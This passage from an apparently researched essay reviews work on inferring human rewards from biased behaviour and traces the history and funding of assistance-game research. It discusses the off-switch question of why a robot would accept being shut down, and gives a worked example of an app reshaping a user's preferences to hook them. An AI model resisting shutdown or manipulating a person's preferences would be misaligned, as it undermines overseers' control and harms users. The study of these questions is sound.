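They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators, some short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, using 8,000 demonstrations from each on small grids. The table gives the average share of the possible reward that a robot earned by optimising the reward it had inferred.

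| Robot's model of the demonstrator | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with the reward known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfectly rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped, but without the extra assumption the robot earned almost no reward (last row), as the impossibility theorem would suggest.

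The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact planning method earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. However, the exact method earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisily rational, so its advantage depended on having the right model of the person. They recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

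### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a robot could learn from a biased person if it knew the bias. They simulated eight biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random problems, seven of the eight could make the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did.

A rational person may act the same way under many different rewards, so watching them may reveal little about which reward they have. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who each had one of four possible rewards and had to merge between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching a three-step driver gave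 about 1 of the 2 bits of information needed to identify the driver's reward, while watching a seven-step driver gave almost none.

But the robot has to account for the bias. When it treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person might stop at a small reward because they have not noticed a larger one further away, and the robot would infer that the larger reward is not worth much more to them. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was still much better than assuming noisy rationality. The people were simulated, so the experiments show how much an accurate model of human biases would help, but not how to get one.

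### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so reward inference is useful only if small errors in the model usually lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the position of a joystick. However small the error in the robot's model of a person, that person's behaviour could still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward.

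Suppose a robot sees a person move a joystick to position 0.3712, and its model assigns that position about the same probability under rewards A and B. The person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under reward B they are 1,000 times more likely than predicted to choose a position within a window one millionth of a unit wide around 0.3712. This changes their total behaviour by only about 0.1%, but it makes the observed position 1,000 times more likely under B than the robot's model predicts.

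Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the positions that the robot happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules out such cases, and found one in log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters θ, to form a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The guarantee is then

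average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model.

The model's error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person faces. If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this upper limit.

The condition roughly means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. In a 2023 talk, Dragan said it probably isn't quite true of people, "but almost".

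They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played, and many misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the robot's model of the human from a near-perfect player to the imitator. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, the pad's position, and one model of an average player represented all ten people.

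Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which requires log-concavity. The two groups disagree mainly about what to expect in practice, and a study of ten people playing a simple game cannot settle that.

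In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) gave a test for which errors in a robot's model of a person are harmless. They call two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. An error is harmless if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some reward equivalent to the person's true one. For instance, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

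A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose someone can have a biscuit now or wait two steps for coffee, which they value three times as much. If each step of waiting halves the coffee's value to them, it is worth only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 biscuits, so they take the biscuit. A robot that assumes they choose perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9 calculates that the wait reduces the coffee's value by only 19%. It infers that a biscuit is worth at least 0.81 coffees, when the true figure is a third. If it can bring either one immediately, it may bring the biscuit even though the person would prefer the coffee.

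### What unlimited data would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what a robot could not learn even with the right model of the person and unlimited data. It does this by finding every change to the reward function that would leave the data the same.

One such change, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it away again when the robot leaves:

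R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ (phi) can give each state any value without changing the best policy in any environment, so a robot does not need to determine which version is right.

Another change to the reward can be dangerous when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose that carrying a mug quickly causes a spill 10% of the time. The person might value a spill at −10 and a safe arrival at +1, for an average of −0.1. Values of +8 for a spill and −1 for a safe arrival also average −0.1, so the person would behave the same way under either reward. In a kitchen with an uneven floor, where half of all fast trips end in a spill, the first reward averages −4.5 and the second averages +3.5, so a robot that had learned the second would hurry. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the effects of actions change in this way, the learned reward may be wrong by any amount.

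Comparisons can resolve this case, because the robot can ask whether a clip with a spill is better than one without. With unlimited noisily rational comparisons of short clips, only the reward for impossible events remains unknown. If the person never makes mistakes, comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes. As with demonstrations, the robot needs the noise to infer how much better one option is than another.

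Knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as outcomes worth 0, 2 and 3, but an even chance of the best or the worst is worth 1.5, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. Noisy answers can provide information about how much better one outcome is than another. That information depends on people making errors in exactly the proportions that the formula predicts, so it is the information most at risk if the model is wrong.

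Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of feedback reduces ambiguity about the reward when each rules out reward functions that the other does not. This supports combining feedback as Jeon and colleagues proposed. But Skalse and colleagues also found that most sources leave similar ambiguity within a single environment, so collecting data in several environments may help more.

### Preferences that change

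All these results assume that the person has a fixed reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* had relaxed this assumption slightly by modeling a person who gradually discovers what they like. The problem is harder when the assistant changes what the person likes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward parameter θ can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The same event can receive a different reward under each θ.

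Suppose a person values an evening of reading at 3 and an evening of videos at 1. A video app could spend one evening showing them teasers, which are worth 0 to them. After that, they would value an evening of videos at 5. Over ten evenings, the two plans compare as follows.

| Plan | By the person's original preferences | By their preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them to read | 30 | 30 |
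| Teasers, then nine evenings of videos | 9 | 45 |

An app that maximises the person's satisfaction at the time will get them hooked. One that always uses their original preferences will avoid this, but it also would not help someone learn to enjoy opera. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

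*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences during interaction, rather than merely revealing them, and that these preferences range from passing wishes to long-term commitments in several layers. If alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, an assistant that has shaped those preferences can count as aligned just as well as one that respects them.

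One reply, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things rather than the target of alignment. This resembles inverse reward design, which treated a written reward as evidence about the intended one. Using preferences this way would require a model of how values lead to preferences, and that model could be wrong in all the ways that a model of behaviour can. The paper also proposes that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that people with different values could agree on.

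These objections matter little for a robot learning how close a mug may come to a laptop, because the task is short and the robot hardly affects what the person wants, but they matter much more for an assistant that someone talks to every day.

### Language models as models of people

At the end of the 2023 talk, Dragan said she had made little progress on modelling people after years of trying, and hoped that what large models had learned about human behaviour would help. Researchers have since tested how well language models predict people.

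In a paper presented in 2025, Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues compared the predictions of several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of people's choices between gambles. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. When asked to infer what someone wanted from their choices, the models gave answers close to people's, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. A language model's account of someone's motives can therefore seem right to a human judge and still be wrong. These models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

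Training on human choices improves the predictions. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that they trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' models did. But when Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions with an order to pick a particular option, Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given in the original task. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the data that have little to do with how people think.

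Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a perfect predictor, because it already assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person will do. Psychology experiments may still help, because participants often play for points or money, so researchers know roughly what the participants are trying to achieve. Shah and colleagues similarly gave their robot the known rewards for some tasks.

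Other researchers simulate users with language models, as in the tests of REVOIR, the system that decides when to ask a question. If real people answer less clearly or consistently than the simulated users did, the assistant may satisfy fewer of their preferences.

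## Who did this work, why, and whether it would have come anyway

Authors usually state their aims at the start of a paper and thank their funders at the end. Neither proves a motive, since people also describe their work to suit the conference. But together with citations and the researchers' later accounts, they give a fair idea of who was worried about catastrophic AI risk and who mainly wanted robots that were easier to use.

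### Aims and funders

Much of the money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and military agencies such as DARPA, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), the usual sponsors of American engineering research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, support AI research largely because they worry about very large harms from AI. Open Philanthropy also funds the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

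The table below covers ten works from the earlier sections. The newest robotics paper among them, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), is about which questions a robot should ask about a person's preferences.

| Work | Published | Stated aim | Funders or employers | Link to long-term AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa, legible motion | *Autonomous Robots*, 2014 | Motion that suits working beside people | NSF, ONR, Intel | None |
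| Javdani and colleagues, joystick control | Robotics: Science and Systems, 2015 | Help users reach a goal the robot doesn't know | NSF, DARPA, ONR, Okawa Foundation | None |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistance games | NeurIPS, 2016 | Define value alignment | DARPA, Berkeley Deep Drive, CHAI, Future of Life Institute, NSF | Cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, inverse reward design | NeurIPS, 2017 | Protect against badly written rewards | CHAI, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, AFOSR, NSF | Cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
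| Bajcsy and colleagues, physical corrections | Conference on Robot Learning, 2017 | Learn from people's pushes during a task | NSF, Open Philanthropy, AFOSR | None in its references |
| Sadigh and colleagues, comparing drives | Robotics: Science and Systems, 2017 | Learn how a person wants a machine to act | Probably NSF | None in its abstract |
| Christiano and colleagues, comparing clips | NeurIPS, 2017 | Teach complex goals with little human effort | OpenAI, DeepMind | Cites both works above |
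| *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* | Artificial General Intelligence, 2017 | Work out when an uncertain robot defers | Australian Research Council | Grew out of a MIRIx workshop |
| Ellis and colleagues, choosing questions | International Conference on Robotics and Automation, 2024 | Learn preferences from fewer answers | Open Philanthropy, ONR | None in its abstract |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, AssistanceZero | International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025 | Train assistants that must infer the user's goal | Open Philanthropy, NSF, a US defence fellowship | Cites Russell and Bostrom on superintelligent AI |

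The NSF entry for Sadigh and colleagues is an inference from an online archive of engineering research, which files their paper under 1545126, a number that looks like an NSF award. MIRIx workshops were local meetings that MIRI supported.

The two papers from before 2016 have ordinary engineering aims, and neither cites any work on long-term AI risk. The older research described in the earlier sections had similar aims. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict taxi routes, Knox and Stone wanted non-programmers to be able to train machines, and Fern and colleagues had in mind software that finds files.

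Physical safety was also a smaller part of these aims than one might expect. In the short biographies printed with the 2014 paper, Srinivasa hopes to make robots' interaction with the world "faster, safer, more robust", while Dragan wants robots to work "seamlessly" with and around people. Other engineers had been working on safe contact for decades. Losey and colleagues trace impedance control to a 1985 paper by Neville Hogan, and they also list robots that stop on contact or move in the direction they are pushed. People could therefore already push a robot fairly safely, and Losey and colleagues wanted the robot to learn from the push as well.

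From 2016, both the funding and the stated aims were mixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened their paper on assistance games with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines with the wrong purpose, and returned to it at the end. They also presented the game as a framework for designing human-robot interaction. Their funders included the Future of Life Institute, a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars, and a DARPA programme on scientific discovery. In the inverse reward design paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues again hoped the work would be useful both in the short term and for value alignment in general.

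Open Philanthropy helped to fund Bajcsy and colleagues to reduce catastrophic risk, but their research was about making a robot arm less tiring to correct. CHAI announced their paper as the work of one of its lead researchers in *Anca Dragan Publishes "Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction"* (2017). Yet none of the paper's 22 references is about AI safety, and it does not cite the assistance games paper that Dragan had co-written the year before, although the longer version from 2021 does.

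Grants also often support a person or a group instead of a project. An NSF graduate fellowship supported Hadfield-Menell while he worked on assistance games. Cassidy Laidlaw held fellowships from both the US defence department and Open Philanthropy while working on AssistanceZero. Funding acknowledgements are therefore better evidence of who paid for a researcher's time than of why the researcher chose the problem.

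### Dragan's account, and the move to AI companies

Dragan co-wrote seven of the ten papers in the table, so her reasons matter most. In the 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment*, she said she had worked on alignment at Berkeley "initially through robotics", because robots needed to be aligned and this was "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". She had been a professor there for eight years, so she was describing work from about 2015 onward.

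She said that earlier in her career she had not worried about objectives, because robots "just didn't work". Everyone knew the robot should pick up the object without hitting anything, but it failed at both. She began to worry at Berkeley, around the time DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Machines were getting better at maximising whatever objective people gave them, and she wondered how people would specify the right one.

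In a 2025 lecture, *What to optimize for*, Dragan traced this interest back a little further, to graduate school, where she felt that deciding what to optimise was a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it. She made it a central pursuit when she joined the faculty. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 paper supports this, since the first open problem it lists is finding the cost function that each observer has in mind. The two accounts are compatible, because a researcher can find that question interesting without fearing a catastrophe.

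Both accounts are recollections, and people tend to remember their careers as more continuous than they were. The 2023 audience included alignment researchers, so it would have been natural to describe robotics as early alignment work. The published papers are better evidence, and they fit the broad outline. Long-term risk appears in the 2016 paper but not in the 2014 one.

In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Anca Dragan*, Dragan wrote that she cared about AI safety because people cannot yet design AI systems that avoid negative side effects. She thought these could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow tools. She was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to "general AI" anytime soon, and her concern was not the usual one about machines that match or exceed people at everything. She was still motivated by catastrophic risk in the sense used here, but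 her forecast was much more cautious than Bostrom's readers might expect.

Dragan later worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, and in 2023 she became director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said increases in AI capability had persuaded her to contribute to alignment in industry as well. By then, two of her former students, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, were running alignment groups at MIT and Princeton. Pieter Abbeel, who introduced apprenticeship learning with Andrew Ng in 2004, listed OpenAI as an affiliation on the 2017 inverse reward design paper.

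These researchers are all connected to one department at Berkeley, so their careers don't show how many roboticists made similar moves. But these researchers could carry ideas with them when they moved, and citations can miss that.

### Would assistance games have come anyway?

Researchers who weren't motivated by concern about catastrophe had already developed most of the methods in the earlier sections, or something close to them, so that concern wasn't necessary for those methods. This is harder to say of assistance games, because they became the basis of Russell's general proposal for AI and the 2016 paper on them cites Bostrom in its second paragraph.

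There is good evidence that others were close to the idea of assistance games. In AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues credit it to both Fern and colleagues' 2014 paper on hidden goals and the 2016 paper. Russell and Dragan co-wrote both the 2016 paper and AssistanceZero, so they were sharing credit for their own idea.

Roboticists and game researchers had also used POMDPs with hidden human intentions. Javdani and colleagues cite two systems for computer-game characters, from 2011 and 2012, that infer what a player wants and help, and a 2012 system for a vehicle that infers where pedestrians are going and avoids them. These systems were not fully independent, because David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee worked on both the 2011 game system and the pedestrian system, and Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez worked on both game systems.

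The strongest evidence that this work would have come anyway is from Javdani and colleagues. In their 2015 paper, they assumed that users move the joystick as if no robot were helping. They knew this was wrong, and at the end of the paper they wrote that they hoped to remove the assumption by "extending our model as a stochastic game". A stochastic game is a Markov decision process with more than one player, so an assistance game is one example. A group with no stated interest in AI risk had therefore described the next step a year before the Berkeley paper.

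That group also had much of the necessary expertise. One of its members, Drew Bagnell, had worked with Kevin Waugh and Brian Ziebart in 2011 on inferring players' rewards from how they behave in a game. Other parts were available from elsewhere:

- Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes had studied in 2012 how a teacher should choose demonstrations so that a robot learns a reward quickly.
- Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues had published in 2013 the reduction that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to turn their game into a POMDP. It came from control theory.

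But no one had combined them. Fern and colleagues' model left out the person's incentive to teach, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered crucial. Cakmak and Lopes included a teacher but made fast learning the teacher's objective, whereas in an assistance game the incentive to teach comes from the shared reward.

The planned stochastic game may also not have included teaching. Javdani and colleagues wanted to account for users who adapt to the help they get. That requires predicting the user better, but the user doesn't necessarily have to give up reward to inform the robot. According to Losey and colleagues, robots in later work on shared autonomy learned how adaptable a person is (2017) or how much the person trusts the robot (2018). Srinivasa co-wrote both papers. Also in 2016, Yanan Li and colleagues used game theory to model a person pushing a robot, but their robot learned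 only how stiff to be.

An engineer who had never thought about superintelligence would still have had a reason to add the missing piece. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that experienced users will give demonstrations that help a robot learn fast, even if its designers assumed that every demonstration would show the best way to do the task. They compared this with other software whose designers had made wrong assumptions about users, and cited an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses.

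Assistance games would therefore probably have appeared within a few years, most likely as a model of how users adapt to robots. The main reason to doubt this is that so few people were involved. Srinivasa supervised Dragan's early work at Carnegie Mellon and co-wrote the joystick paper, which compared its method with her policy blending, so eight of the ten works in the table come from one small network of researchers. If two or three of them had chosen other careers, assistance games could have taken much longer to appear.

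Unlike the earlier robotics papers discussed here, the off-switch game addresses why a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot arm that struggles to pick up a cup can't resist, so the question occurs only to someone thinking about much more capable machines. Stuart Armstrong had written a technical report at Oxford in 2010 on making a machine indifferent to changes in its objective, and MIRI researchers took up the problem of shutdown in 2015. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered the off-switch question with tools from decision theory. Without concern about catastrophic risk, researchers would probably have asked that question much later.

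### How much does unfocused research count?

The same disagreement exists about AI safety as a whole. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) argued that people who worry about advanced AI underestimate how much ordinary academics contribute. Leech was writing for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of them favoured AI safety partly because so few people seemed to be working on it, with one 2017 estimate putting the number below 100.

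Leech compared this group with academic computer scientists who work on AI, of whom there were roughly 84,000 to 103,000. The share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety is

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety. Leech then assumed that a unit of this academic work is 80% less effective than one aimed directly at the problem.

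Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.45% + 0.2% = 0.65%, or 585 people, who count as 117 after the 80% discount. A review of safety research in 2019 included about 110 researchers, so on these figures the two groups contribute about equally. Leech's own estimates had such wide ranges that he warned readers not to trust the averages.

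Leech listed nine kinds of useful academic work, four of which appear in earlier sections: inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER, active reward learning and measures of empowerment.

The first commenter gave Leech's view about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of its core problems. The commenter guessed that focused researchers do about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented figures above, an academic's relevant work would then be worth about 8% as much as a focused researcher's, a discount of 92% instead of 80%.

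The commenter also pointed out that Leech had found nine academic contributions in two decades, but had named two from focused researchers in a single year that seemed more important. They were a report on AI as a collection of services and a paper on trained models that develop their own objectives. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that came to mind. The comparison also depends on what counts as progress, because the two newer works mainly described possible problems and futures, whereas inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER are methods that people can run.

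Another commenter thought research could lose anywhere from 10% to 98% of its usefulness if its authors do not know about the risk. At 98%, the 585 academics in the example would count as about 12. Nobody in the discussion had data to narrow this range. The commenter added that if the loss is large, people should persuade academics to work on the problem for the right reasons rather than ignore them.

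Robotics is one case to compare with these guesses, and no single discount fits it. Research with no connection to AI risk supplied nearly all the mathematics of assistance games, so a 98% discount looks far too high for that work. But the same research contributed almost nothing to the question of why a machine would accept being switched off, which fits the claim that some core problems need direct attention.

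The case also shows how hard it is to sort researchers into academics and members of the focused safety effort. Leech counted safety research at universities as part of the focused effort and left CHAI out of the academic total. By that rule, Dragan's work on legible motion counts as academic and her paper on assistance games does not, although she wrote them within about two years of each other. One commenter noted that several academics outside effective altruism had received money from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for AI safety research, which makes the line even harder to draw.

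Leech expected companies to do more of this work as AI improved, because they would be legally liable for harm and would need systems that behave well. A commenter who was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics said they had to build extra models to check that each scan showed the right body part the right way up. Commercial pressure works for failures like this, which customers notice, but it may do less for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause serious harm.

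Another commenter distinguished between improving a field in general and working on the problem itself. General progress helps with any related problem, but it helps less as the field grows and branches out. On that view, academics had already contributed much to alignment and would contribute less per person later, unless alignment became one of the field's own concerns. In a later review of the post, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

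### Counting safety papers

Alignment has since become one of the field's concerns. A count published in 2026 used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on title and abstract. Of the 55,794 papers, it classified 2,328 as AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

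Much of this growth came from people with no visible connection to the organisations that started the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on a prepared list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had such a link, or 16%. Open Philanthropy was by far the most common philanthropic funder, acknowledged in 120 papers over the whole period.

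These figures fit Leech's prediction that academics would do more safety research over time. They are weak evidence of motive, because a researcher can worry about catastrophe without funding from a safety organisation, or write about safety because it has become fashionable. The figure for links to safety organisations is also a lower bound, since the search covered only listed names and could miss an acknowledgement deep in an appendix.

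The count is even weaker evidence about robotics. It leaves out robotics conferences and everything before 2019, so it could include only AssistanceZero of the ten works in the table above. A classifier that reads titles and abstracts would also have been unlikely to label the paper on legible motion as AI safety. Part of the recorded growth may therefore come from researchers now using the word "alignment" for work they would once have called preference learning or human-robot interaction.

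### Tools, problems and adoption

How much robotics contributed to alignment depends partly on the kind of contribution. Some researchers supplied tools, others stated the problems those tools were for, and others got people to use them.

Researchers in robotics and machine learning developed most of the tools for ordinary engineering reasons, and alignment researchers acknowledge this in their papers. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, they listed earlier work that had treated other behaviour the same way, including studies of joystick inputs by Javdani and colleagues and of feedback on robot paths by Jain and colleagues.

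The problem is older than either field. Besides Wiener's warning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited a 1975 management article by Steven Kerr, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which describes organisations that reward the wrong behaviour. The Berkeley researchers added a precise definition that covered both a household robot and a far more powerful AI system. Roboticists who only wanted a better joystick did not need a definition that broad. The Berkeley researchers had a reason to want one because they were concerned about the long-term future of AI, so that concern probably mattered more for the definition than for the tools.

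Learning from comparisons reached language models through OpenAI and DeepMind, where Christiano and colleagues had a safety aim and enough computing power to try it with deep neural networks. It then spread because it made products more useful. Assistance games had a better-developed theory of how a machine should deal with an uncertain goal, but nine years after the 2016 paper, Laidlaw and colleagues still called them "a poorly studied method" for training assistants. They attributed this to the difficulty of planning under uncertainty and the need for an accurate model of the user. These obstacles have little to do with why researchers invented assistance games.

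Robotics may also have influenced AI companies more through people than through particular algorithms. In the summary of the 2025 lecture, Dragan wrote that her experience of deciding what robots should optimise was "coming in handy" for making Google's Gemini useful and safe. She did not name any method from her robotics research that Google uses to train Gemini.
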